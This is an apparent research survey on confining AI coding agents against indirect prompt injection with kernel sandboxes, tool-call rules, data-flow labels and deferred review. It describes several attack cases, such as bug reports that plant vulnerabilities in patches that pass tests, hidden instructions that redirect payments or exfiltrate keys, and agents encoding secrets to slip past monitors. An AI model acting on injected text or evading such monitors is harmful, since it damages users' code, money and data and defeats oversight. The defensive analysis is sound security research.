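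Passing tests are weak evidence that an injected instruction hasn't put a vulnerability in an agent's code. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) gave misleading bug reports to three repair agents, using five models from Anthropic and Google. In the worst case, 91% of the patches that passed every test contained the vulnerability the report was meant to introduce. Earlier attacks they tried for comparison stayed below 20%. The models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may resist better, but a test suite still checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

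Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or that a reviewer is careless. A careful reviewer might catch the flaw, but an attacker can also try to make the agent's report less suspicious.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested this kind of concealment. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. In one scenario, the user asks an email assistant about urgent messages, and a planted message has the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

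Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so real attackers would usually find the same models harder to attack. Participants could also try repeatedly, as some real attackers can.

The organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's existing task, such as adding a hidden weakness while fixing a bug. A rule about commands or files is unlikely to distinguish these actions from the task. AppArmor's log doesn't help much either, because a permitted write normally leaves no entry. Dana has to read the changed lines in git's diff instead of relying on the agent's description.

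### Does containment still cap the damage?

A defender of containment could accept all this and still argue that the profile limits the worst case. An attacker who controls the agent gets at most P instead of everything Dana can use, and if the task is narrow, P contains little worth having. David C recommends safeguards outside the model for much the same reason.

The reply is strongest for read-only tasks. Suppose Dana asks which parts of the project use an outdated library. The agent needs a few search programs and permission to read the source code, but no interpreter, network connection or write access. A profile that allows only this prevents every goal in the table except the misleading summary.

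Data could still leak through the answer. Willison points out that loading an image or clicking a link can pass information to an attacker. The harness can prevent this by displaying the answer as plain text, without images or active links. An attacker could still make Dana overlook some uses of the library, which would be annoying, but Dana could easily check for them with an ordinary search.

Other read-only tasks have more at stake. David C describes a system that scores job applications, where one applicant has hidden text in a CV asking the model to approve it. Restrictions on files and networks don't help, because the attacker wants a better score and the system's purpose is to produce scores. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), design advice for agents, likewise excludes misinformation in an agent's response from its scope. How well containment limits the damage from a read-only task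 therefore depends on what people do with the answer.

For a coding task, the reply is only partly right. The attacker can't reach Dana's SSH keys, other projects or other GitHub repositories, which greatly limits what they can do. The local copy of the project is exposed, but Dana can restore most of it from GitHub.

Under Meta's rule, this agent would still need supervision if Dana's project contains private data. The rule allows an unsupervised agent only two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Dana's agent would have all three while it fixes the test, even without a network connection, because changing state counts even if no data leaves. This makes Meta's version broader than Willison's.

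In Meta's coding example, the developers keep the second and third properties and remove the first by filtering the agent's sources according to who wrote them. This is feasible inside a company where employees write most of the code and documentation. In an open-source project that accepts bug reports and code from strangers, the same filter would remove much of the information the agent needs.

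The profile also limits damage only while it applies. Bouras and colleagues describe an injected note with instructions for an agent to replace a signing key in a project's login code with one the attacker knows. On Dana's computer, this would be an ordinary edit to a source file and would do no immediate harm. But if Dana merged the branch and deployed the software, the attacker could forge logins on the live service, where the code runs with the server's permissions and can access customer data.

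## How much does operating-system containment reduce successful attacks in tests?

Very few published tests compare the number of successful attacks with and without AppArmor, seccomp or Landlock. Only one appears to do this with an AppArmor profile. It replayed scripted commands without a model, and the profile stopped 17 of 25 harmful effects. In a small test of a live model, harmful runs fell from 10 of 12 to none when Landlock and seccomp were on, but two of the four legitimate runs failed under the same restrictions. No published test seems to combine a live model, planted instructions and an AppArmor profile written for the task.

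Results from different studies are also hard to compare. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. None of the researchers who proposed isolation designs retested them with the kind of search that exposed the gaps in denylists.

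An injected instruction does damage only if the agent acts on it and the controls let the action through:

*P*(attack succeeds) = *P*(agent attempts it) × *P*(controls permit it, given the attempt)

An attack success rate is the chance that the model attempts the injected action multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Containment mainly changes the second. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ajar* that if a model ignores an injection, the attack counts as a failure even though the defence was never tested. A low rate may therefore reflect a careful model, even if the containment profile is useless. Replaying the attacker's commands without a model tests the controls alone, because every command is attempted.

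### Scripted attacks under AppArmor

In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) ran 65 scripts on a Linux machine stocked with decoy files. Eight scripts did legitimate work, and 57 attempted something the policy forbade. Jing compared the files before and after each script and counted an escape only if a forbidden change had occurred. With no control in place, 25 of the 57 escaped. The other 32 had no recorded effect even without a control, so their failure to escape when a control is in place is not evidence that it works.

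The study is mainly about a policy gate, ordinary software that the program running the commands calls before each one. The gate identifies the operation, the program and the files involved, follows any links, and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". With the gate on, escapes fell from 25 to zero, and all eight legitimate scripts ran.

Jing then wrote the same policy as an AppArmor profile and ran the scripts again. Eight of the 25 escapes remained, and the legitimate scripts again ran normally. Jing's main explanation is that a profile can't stop a process from destroying the contents of a folder it is allowed to write to. Dana's profile has this weakness too, since it lets an injected agent delete the local repository. A separate rule in the gate protects the root of the working folder.

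This doesn't make the gate a replacement for AppArmor, because Jing lists several things it can't judge:

- It covers only files, so it misses effects such as a network request.
- It judges consecutive statements separately, so a variable set in one doesn't affect its reading of the next.
- It can't work out which program a bare name refers to if the command gives no path.
- It has no information about whether the user wanted the action.

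The kernel avoids the middle two problems because it checks the operation after the shell has resolved every name and variable, and AppArmor also has network rules. Neither mechanism solves the last problem.

The lack of false interceptions also depends on how strictly the gate's results are enforced. When Jing blocked "ask" results as well as denials, all eight legitimate scripts failed, because the gate had returned "ask" for comment lines and other template text. Removing that text before the check fixed the problem. Jing also wrote the rules, the scripts and the expected results, and acknowledges that they may share blind spots.

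Some tests of kernel mechanisms include no attack scenario. In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a person marks each file as open, forbidden, or readable but not to be sent anywhere. They checked 19 properties 30 times each, for example that a process can no longer send data over an existing connection once it has read a restricted file. All 570 runs passed. This is good evidence that the rules work on the tested paths, but it isn't an attack success rate of zero, because no model took part and a person could still mark the wrong file as open.

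### A larger benchmark with a modelled sandbox

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, is an earlier Windows study of the same gate. Its 313 cases include 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation. The rest tamper with approvals or introduce faults such as a missing policy file. Jing tested eight variants of the system. These are the four that matter most here:

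| Configuration | Effective attack success |
|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 98.3% |
| Policy gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| Full set of checks, without an operating system sandbox | 30.8% |
| The same checks, with the sandbox | 7.7% |

The rates cover the 117 disguised attacks that could run. The last two configurations differ only in the sandbox, which stopped three quarters of the attacks that the other checks had missed, cutting successful attacks from 36 to 9. Adding the sandbox also led to false denials of six of the 54 normal operations (11.1%). All six occurred because the gate and the sandbox allowed writing in different folders.

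However, the 7.7% is a prediction. For the full benchmark, Jing modelled the sandbox's behaviour using assumptions about which operations it would refuse. An attack counted as successful if the checks would have permitted it, whether or not anyone ran it.

Jing also ran 94 of the disguised attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. This result matches the model only by coincidence. The model had predicted 3.0% for those 66 attacks. Across all 94, it predicted five successes, none of which was among the five attacks that took effect. For example, in the model, a sandbox that blocks writes outside the workspace also blocks deletions there. The real sandbox restricted deletions only on the drive that held the workspace, and one attack deleted a file on another drive.

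A paired comparison gives a better estimate of the sandbox's own effect. Jing ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and then off. Of these, 45 executed only when it was off and none executed only when it was on, so the sandbox stopped about half. That result comes from one Windows sandbox and one set of commands, so the percentage can't be applied to AppArmor. Modelled and real results can also differ on Linux, where a missing kernel feature can silently widen a network rule, so a test has to run the profile on the machine rather than just check its text.

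### A live model behind Landlock and seccomp

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. The researchers gave an agent running on a small open-weight model tools for files, shell commands and web requests, then planted instructions in project files and in a simulated tool result. They counted a run as harmful if a fake secret reached a test server, the agent contacted an unauthorised server, or a protected file changed. To check this, they inspected the files and the requests the servers received rather than relying on the security controls' logs.

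One set of runs used NVIDIA's OpenShell with either a permissive or a restrictive policy. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenShell uses seccomp to intercept every socket call the agent makes and pass it to a supervisor, while Landlock limits which file paths the agent can access. A larger set of runs used a Docker container with no network and with protected files mounted read-only.

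| Setup | Restrictions | Harmful runs | Legitimate runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Permissive policy | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | No network, few writable files | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Docker | None beyond the container | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Docker | No network, protected files read-only | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Docker | The same, but the host sends approved requests | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

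The restrictions prevented every harmful outcome, partly by making some of the work impossible. All 12 legitimate Docker runs that failed needed the network. When the researchers let a program on the host send requests to approved servers, those tasks worked again, but some of the attacks also succeeded. In four runs with a live model, the agent sent the secret to a server that the task itself needed to use.

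The policy let the agent read the secret by design, because real agents often read configuration files. The test therefore doesn't measure how well Landlock would protect a secret that the task doesn't need.

The zero counts are also weaker evidence of containment than they appear. In 24 of the 36 unrestricted Docker runs, the attack did no harm, so the container had nothing to prevent. In the Docker runs, the harness also refused some actions before they reached the container, so the kernel wasn't responsible for all of the prevention. The OpenShell runs had no such earlier checks. Even if all 36 restricted Docker runs were independent, zero harmful outcomes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. They weren't independent, because each task ran twice. The study also used only one model and attacks that didn't adapt.

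The test of AgentBouncer was larger. AgentBouncer also controls system calls, but a language model decided the unusual cases, so the result doesn't measure what a fixed profile can do.

The workplace test by Zheng and colleagues used fixed kernel rules but no planted instructions. The rules missed 28 unsafe outcomes. Some were harmful chat messages or harmful text inside a permitted file. Others were changes inside a service, such as a database edit, which the rules didn't cover. Attacks with these goals would probably also get past an AppArmor profile.

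### Why AgentDojo says little about kernel profiles

Most published attack success rates for agents come from AgentDojo, which pairs 97 legitimate tasks with a set of planted instructions. Its agents manage simulated bank accounts, email and similar services.

Sharma and colleagues work through one of the banking tasks, in which the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. The attacker has planted text in the same notice to make the agent redirect payment 6, a music subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool with different arguments.

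In AgentDojo, that tool is a function that edits a simulated account in the benchmark program's memory. Redirecting the payment doesn't open a protected file, start a program or contact a bank, so the kernel never receives a request that an AppArmor rule could refuse. AppArmor could block the program's connection to the model's provider, but the agent can't run without it. A profile that let the program run would leave the attack success rate unchanged, and someone could wrongly conclude that AppArmor doesn't work.

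Connecting the tool to a real bank wouldn't help much in this case, because the same program would send both payment changes to the same address, and they would differ only inside an encrypted request.

Other benchmarks have the same limitation. *SafeHarness* (2026) simulates all tool execution so that experiments are repeatable and can't damage a real system. Simulation is a sensible way to test a model's judgment or a check on tool calls.

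Simulation also leaves out what kernel rules do well. Zheng and colleagues note that simulated tests judge the tool call but not what a script or another program does afterwards. In their own test of project rules, they put some violations inside scripts and build files. Three systems that check tool calls detected only 34–40% of all violations, while the kernel rules detected more than three quarters. AgentDojo has no such indirect effects, so it can't measure this advantage.

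### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed evaluation, researchers run the same prepared attacks against every defence, while in an adaptive one, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack when it fails. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues studied twelve published defences, and for most of them the reported attack success was near zero on fixed tests. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

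Those defences tried to recognise malicious text or train the model to resist it, so an attacker could look for wording that got through. Fixed rules such as AppArmor's may hold up better because the wording of an attack can't change them. In one small test, an adaptive attack did no better than a non-adaptive one against Progent, which applies fixed rules to tool calls. But an attacker can still adapt to a kernel profile by choosing a goal that requires only actions the profile permits.

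The reduction measured on a fixed set of attacks depends heavily on which goals the researchers included. Dana's profile would stop every attack if the only goals were to read the SSH key and contact an unknown server, but none if the only goals were to commit a harmful change and weaken the tests. A mixture could produce almost any figure in between, with the same profile and the same model. A real attacker who has read the profile will pick from the goals that still work.

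Repeated attempts widen the gap in attack success between actions the profile permits and those it forbids. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in which attack success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. With more attempts, the agent is more likely to try the attacker's action at least once, which is enough for the attack to succeed if the profile permits that action. If the profile forbids it, more attempts don't help the attacker, as long as the kernel enforces the rule correctly.

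Attackers can also adapt by targeting the security boundary itself. Rashidi reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each entry had to cross a security boundary, not just change a model's answers. Tests that use a fixed set of injected instructions wouldn't include such exploits.

An attack success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks applies only to those attacks. `fix` is guaranteed not to connect to the internet because no rule permits a connection and the kernel refuses anything the rules don't permit. A low attack success rate can't replace this reasoning, though testing can reveal a mistake in it.

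### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing experiment would run one agent on the same tasks, with the same planted instructions, under several levels of confinement, while keeping the model, harness and approval settings fixed.

| Condition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| No added confinement | How often the attacks work anyway |
| A seccomp filter alone | The effect of removing kernel functions |
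| The filter and a general AppArmor profile | The protection a typical container gives |
| The filter and a profile for the task | The benefit of narrowing the profile |
| The agent's own sandbox | Whether AppArmor improves on what developers already have |

The tasks need real files, programs and network connections, which two existing benchmarks could supply. *INFUSE* (2026) runs a terminal agent in a new Docker container for each task, once without an attack and once with each suitable attack, and records what the agent reads, writes and executes. *Skill-Inject* (2026) also uses isolated containers with real files and keeps the final working folder and command history. Docker can apply custom AppArmor and seccomp rules to a container, so researchers could add the conditions above without building a new benchmark.

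Someone who hasn't seen the attacks should write the profiles, basing them on harmless runs of similar tasks. Otherwise the author could block exactly the files that the attacks use.

The researchers should then sort the attackers' goals into three groups and report the results for each separately: goals that need something the profile forbids, goals that use access the profile grants but the task doesn't need, and goals that need only the access the task needs. A single average would mostly reflect how many goals were in each group.

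Every goal needs three kinds of attack. A fixed injection allows comparison with earlier work. An adaptive attacker, who can read the profile, should get one, ten and a hundred attempts. A scripted replay would run the necessary commands without the model to check whether the profile permits the attack. Sharma and colleagues use a similar measure for tool calls, called attack admission, in which a defence admits an attack if it allows every call the attack needs.

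Their measure of excess permissions would also transfer to kernel rules. The tester offers the defence a range of actions that the task doesn't need and gives each a weight for the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for something irreversible that affects other people or money. The score is

leakage = (total weight of unneeded actions the defence permits) ÷ (total weight of unneeded actions offered)

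A profile that forbids everything allows no successful attacks, so the experiment must also measure how much confinement interferes with legitimate work. The measures are benign utility (the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack), the same share under attack, the number of false denials, and the extra time and model use that denials cause.

Earlier studies suggest some precautions. The researchers should judge success by changed files and received data. They should also look for encoded secrets, because Singh and Srinivasa found three leaks that their original detector had missed. They must keep the records out of the agent's reach, because two of Jing's scripts attacked the experiment's own log and one erased 47 rows. They should also restore the machine before each run, because leftover changes once made it look as if Jing's gate had let an attack through.

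The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 runs for each group of goals and each condition, preferably spread over many tasks.

The profile for the task should bring the attack success rate for the first group of goals close to zero, however many attempts the attacker gets. The rate for the second group should fall as the profile becomes narrower, and the rate for the third should barely change. If the third group's rate fell sharply, the researchers should first check whether the profile had broken the legitimate task.

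## What can be added to stop misuse of permitted commands, and at what cost?

To catch an injected instruction that stays within the access Dana's task needs, a system needs information that a kernel rule about a single action lacks. Researchers have tried four ways of supplying it: splitting the task so that the part exposed to an attacker's text can do less, checking the arguments of each tool call, tracking where data came from, and waiting to see what the agent does next. Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, whose simulated tools never involve the kernel, so it measures how well these systems judge tool calls, not how they would work alongside AppArmor.

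### Splitting the task into stages

Dana's task already has a separate push phase. Sandlock, the sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, lets a developer divide a task more finely. Wang and Zheng describe pipelines in which each stage runs in its own sandbox, with its own file and network limits, and sends its output to the next stage through a pipe (a one-way channel between processes). In their example, one stage reads a private spreadsheet and the next converts the text to capitals. An attacker who takes over the second stage gets whatever comes through the pipe but can't open the folder that holds the spreadsheet.

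Suppose a stranger's bug report prompted Dana's request. The task could have four stages:

| Stage | Can read | Can write | Network | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | The bug report | Nothing | None | The name of the failing test |
| Fix the code | The project, but not the report | Source code and a temporary folder | None | A patch |
| Check the patch | The patch and a clean copy of the project | A temporary folder | None | The test result and a list of changed files |
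| Push | The finished commit | Git's record of the remote branches | The project's repository, through the proxy | Nothing |

As before, only the fixed push command has network access. But the harness sends text to the model from outside these sandboxes, so it has to start a new conversation for each stage. If the model chose the commands for the fix in a conversation that contained the bug report, the report could influence those commands even though no process in the fix stage could open it.

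The split works best when little has to pass between stages. Here the harness can check the test name against the existing tests, so an instruction hidden in the report can at most select the wrong test. But if the model needs the reporter's description of the correct behaviour to fix the bug, the harness has to pass on that untrusted text, which may contain instructions. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this limit. Sandlock restricts what a stage can do but not the content it sends down the pipe, and it can't check whether the developer divided the task sensibly.

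A comment planted in the source code can also still lead the fix stage to write a harmful change into the patch.

One of Wang and Zheng's ten checks confirmed that a stage couldn't read a folder that a neighbouring stage could. This shows that the sandbox enforces the split, but they did not measure how often attacks succeed. The closest evidence on attacks comes from Bouras and colleagues, who found that dividing permissions among four agents stopped most of the injections that had succeeded under a shared policy. Sandlock adds little delay, so most of the overhead is the extra model conversations and the work of designing a split for each kind of task.

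### Rules on the arguments of a tool call

A narrower check is possible when the agent acts through specific tools instead of a general shell. If Dana's harness offered a tool for pushing branches, a rule could fix its arguments:

```
allow push_branch when repository = "dana/shop" and branch = "fix-price-test"
```

The *Progent* system (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules of this kind. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else.

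The rules often have to change during the task. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read emails and post messages. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both the legitimate request for more access and the attacker's request reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

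Progent therefore treats narrowing and widening differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A proposed policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and Progent applies it automatically. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison, so a manipulated model can propose an expansion but can't disguise it as a narrowing. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

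Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Rules written from the request alone, without later updates, reduced it to 2.5%. For the 1.0% result, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules to simulate a careless user. The result therefore depends on the model that updates the rules not being misled by injected text, rather than on a user refusing expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this as a weakness, because hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to loosen the limits. The solver check solves this problem only if someone refuses the wrong expansions.

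Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the author of the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran the whole study three times:

| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

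The adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, so that the model updating the rules would permit it. It succeeded less often than the standard attack, probably because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Its low success rate may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the defence. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

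Neither team tested an attack that uses only authorised tool calls. Narisetty and colleagues name such a test as the next experiment. Shi and colleagues place these attacks outside Progent's scope, and give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

Argument rules also lose much of their value if the agent has a general shell tool. That tool's only argument is a command line, so rules on it have the same weaknesses as the harness's command lists.

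### Payments to people the user already knows

Progent derives its rules from the user's request, which may omit details the rules need. For example, "pay the bill, like last month" doesn't include an account number, so a rule based on it can't specify the recipient.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, start from an organisation's written policy instead. A language model turns the policy into rules once, in advance, and ordinary code enforces them in microseconds. When the code checks a call, it uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an injected claim that the user has approved a payment has no effect. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, this process produced three rules:

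- The agent may send money only to recipients the user named or has paid before.
- It may set a password only if the user supplied it.
- It may not change anything unless the user asked for a change.

With these rules, attack success fell from 46.5% to zero across 288 combinations of task and attack. With Progent, attack success was 5.6% for the same agent and attacks, and most of Progent's failures came from requests that didn't name the recipient's account.

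The zero means that no money or password change reached the attacker. But in 8 of the 288 cases, the agent responded to the injected instruction by paying somebody in the account's transaction history, usually someone the user had recently had dinner with. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and moved $41,250, mostly in four payments of $10,000 made during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The rules allowed these payments because the recipients were familiar, and the third rule counted any payment to a known recipient as requested.

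An attacker may gain nothing from such a payment, but the user still loses control of the money. If a similar rule allowed pushes to any repository Dana has used before, an injected instruction could publish private code in one of Dana's public repositories. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring a request for the particular payment, but they have not tested this.

Stricter rules also block more legitimate work. Ordinary banking tasks succeeded 70.8% of the time with the rules and 79.2% without them, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. One blocked task asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The problem was much worse in the Slack tasks, which often require the agent to act on names or addresses it finds by reading. Correcting one ineffective rule for those tasks cut executed attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut the success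 rate on harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Rules written by a model can also fail even without an attack. In a customer-service test, the instruction to authenticate the user before any other action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated. NOMOS checks for such errors before enforcing any rules. When Yu and colleagues turned off these checks for a set of airline rules, 8 of the 14 resulting rules couldn't work.

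### Labels that follow the data

Whether an account number or a file's contents should influence an action depends partly on where they came from. In information-flow control, a system labels data and carries the labels along as the data moves. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may receive the data. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the aim for agents as preventing untrusted data from influencing privileged tool calls and other sensitive actions without authorisation.

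FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links showing which events may have influenced others. Labels spread through the graph by simple rules. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and it is secret if it is sensitive input or depends on a secret event. FORGE can then block an action *a* under this condition:

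block(*a*) = sends data outside(*a*) ∧ tainted(*a*) ∧ secret(*a*)

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document with a planted instruction, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Reading either document is allowed, and so is sending an email that depends on neither. FORGE blocks this email because both documents came before it in the graph.

A language model's output may depend on everything in its prompt, so FORGE links each response to all the earlier messages the model received. Once the model has read an untrusted document, every later action in that conversation is tainted. If the policy forbids all tainted actions with consequences, the agent can do very little.

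Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The harness repeated the user's request after each set of tool results, a simple defence that all three conditions shared:

| Policy | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Strict labels on everything the model has read | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Rules about where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

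The argument rules check whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so the agent can still act after reading untrusted text. They recovered about 29 percentage points of lost work with almost no change in attack success, but still stopped the agent from completing about one in five tasks.

### Mandatory access control for tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to tools instead of files. SEAgent gives each tool fixed labels for what it acts on, the type of operation (read, write or execute), how sensitive that operation is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. Its rules forbid certain paths between tools. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write or execution if unfiltered information from an external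 tool led to it.

With SEAgent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.1% to zero. In a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked actions in about 5% of tasks that needed three or more tools and in none of the simpler ones. These false denials occurred when the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false denials but also let through an instruction planted in an article.

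SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so its rules form a denylist of paths. The rule above applies to external tools, so as written it wouldn't cover a comment in a local source file. Dana could extend it by labelling the file-reading tool as untrusted, but SEAgent would then block every edit that followed a read, including the repair. A general shell tool is even harder to label, because the same tool reads both trusted and untrusted files and writes code.

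Labels also can't settle cases where the user wants the agent to act on untrusted data. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a system that plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. In one test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An injected instruction in the message substituted the attacker's ID. The agent called the right tools in the right order but gave the attacker access.

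### How ordinary programs lose the labels

Suppose Dana's agent runs a Python script that writes averages from a customer spreadsheet to a new file. A tool-level tracker records that the agent ran Python, but unless it also follows the script's file operations, it can't connect the new file to the spreadsheet, so the new file doesn't get the spreadsheet's confidentiality label. FORGE has this limitation because it covers only the tools and network libraries its developers have connected to it. It can't detect a network connection that a script opens in some other way.

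ActPlane, a kernel tracker by Zheng and colleagues, can follow what a script does by labeling processes, files and network connections and passing those labels on as programs run. It can enforce a rule that data read from `.env` must not reach the network, even if a child process reads the file. ActPlane slowed agent tasks by 1.9% and a large compilation by up to 8.4%.

But the kernel can't track what happens to the data inside the program. If one process reads the spreadsheet and the price list and then writes two files, the kernel has no record of which file contains customer data, so a cautious tracker labels both. When a test runner reads hundreds of project files, its results may inherit every label in the project, and the labels soon stop distinguishing anything. ActPlane also doesn't examine file contents, so it can't compare the output with the spreadsheet.

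The main alternative is to compare values, using a monitor that records the words and numbers in a sensitive file and searches outgoing data for them. The labels stay precise until a program compresses, encodes or recalculates the values, or a model paraphrases them. An agent following an attacker's instructions might do any of these on purpose.

### Deciding later

The systems above allow or block an action when the agent attempts it, but at that moment an attack may look exactly like legitimate work. KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues, adds a third option: letting the agent continue while the monitor holds back the action's effect on the outside world.

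The agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It can reach the project folder and the network only through a monitor on the host. An action then goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a file or sends a request, and the monitor intercepts it. A tool call and a script look the same at this point.
2. The monitor applies a fixed policy. It refuses the action if a rule forbids it. It releases the action if trusted sources supplied the values that steer it, such as a destination, and the destination may receive the data. It defers anything else.
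3. A deferred file change goes into a staging layer. The agent sees the changed file, but the real project folder stays as it was. The monitor holds a deferred request that would change something elsewhere, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
4. The agent carries on, and the monitor groups later effects with the one it is holding, because they may depend on it.
5. Before any of these effects would become irreversible, and at the latest when the task ends, a separate decision-maker reviews them. This can be a person, but by default it is a language model. It receives the user's request, the record of what happened and the untrusted text involved.
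6. If the decision-maker approves, the monitor applies the changes and sends the held requests. Otherwise it discards them and tells the agent.

The monitor has to get an immediate decision on a request that fetches information, because the agent needs the real answer to continue.

Hempel and colleagues give the example of a setup guide that tells an agent to install a git hook. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt normal work. KAIROS defers the change. When the agent later makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks that request, and the decision-maker now has good evidence for discarding the hook.

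On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, the attack success rate fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence, but the researchers ran each condition only once, so the small improvement is probably due to chance. Without deferral, when the monitor refused everything the policy couldn't approve, attack success stayed about the same but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

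The policy alone released 83% of effects in the harmless runs. If Dana personally decided on the rest, Dana would face far fewer decisions than with a prompt for every command, and each would come with evidence of what happened next.

The monitor adds about 1.9 ms to a file operation and 1.2 ms to a network request. The deciding model increases token use by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. Holding effects also disrupts long tasks, because later steps may need a real result rather than a stand-in. In a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their work with KAIROS and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

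The attack tests used AgentDojo's simulated tool calls instead of the virtual machine. An adapter turned these calls into events for the monitor, and the researchers specified for the policy which argument of each tool named a destination. In real use, the monitor receives information only about files and network requests, so it may have to defer to the deciding model more often.

### What KAIROS guarantees

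Hempel and colleagues separate what their system guarantees from what they can only measure. Confinement is guaranteed, provided the virtual machine, the monitor and the host work correctly:

- Every effect on the project folder or the network passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

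These guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely. They don't cover the text of the agent's answer, and they assume that the model's provider, which the agent has to contact, isn't working with the attacker.

Authorization has no such guarantee. The monitor infers where a value came from by comparing it with values the agent received earlier, so an agent that deliberately encodes a secret may get it past the policy. Hempel and colleagues assume that an injected agent won't do this. The model that decides whether to allow an action can also make mistakes, and an attacker can try to cause them through the untrusted text the model has to read.

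KAIROS limits the damage if an attack fools the model that decides whether to allow an action. The monitor treats an unreadable answer from the model as a refusal. The model can approve only actions that the policy deferred, not ones it refused, so a developer can write explicit rules that block the most dangerous actions whatever the model decides. The researchers left such rules out of their experiments so that their knowledge of the attacks wouldn't influence the results.

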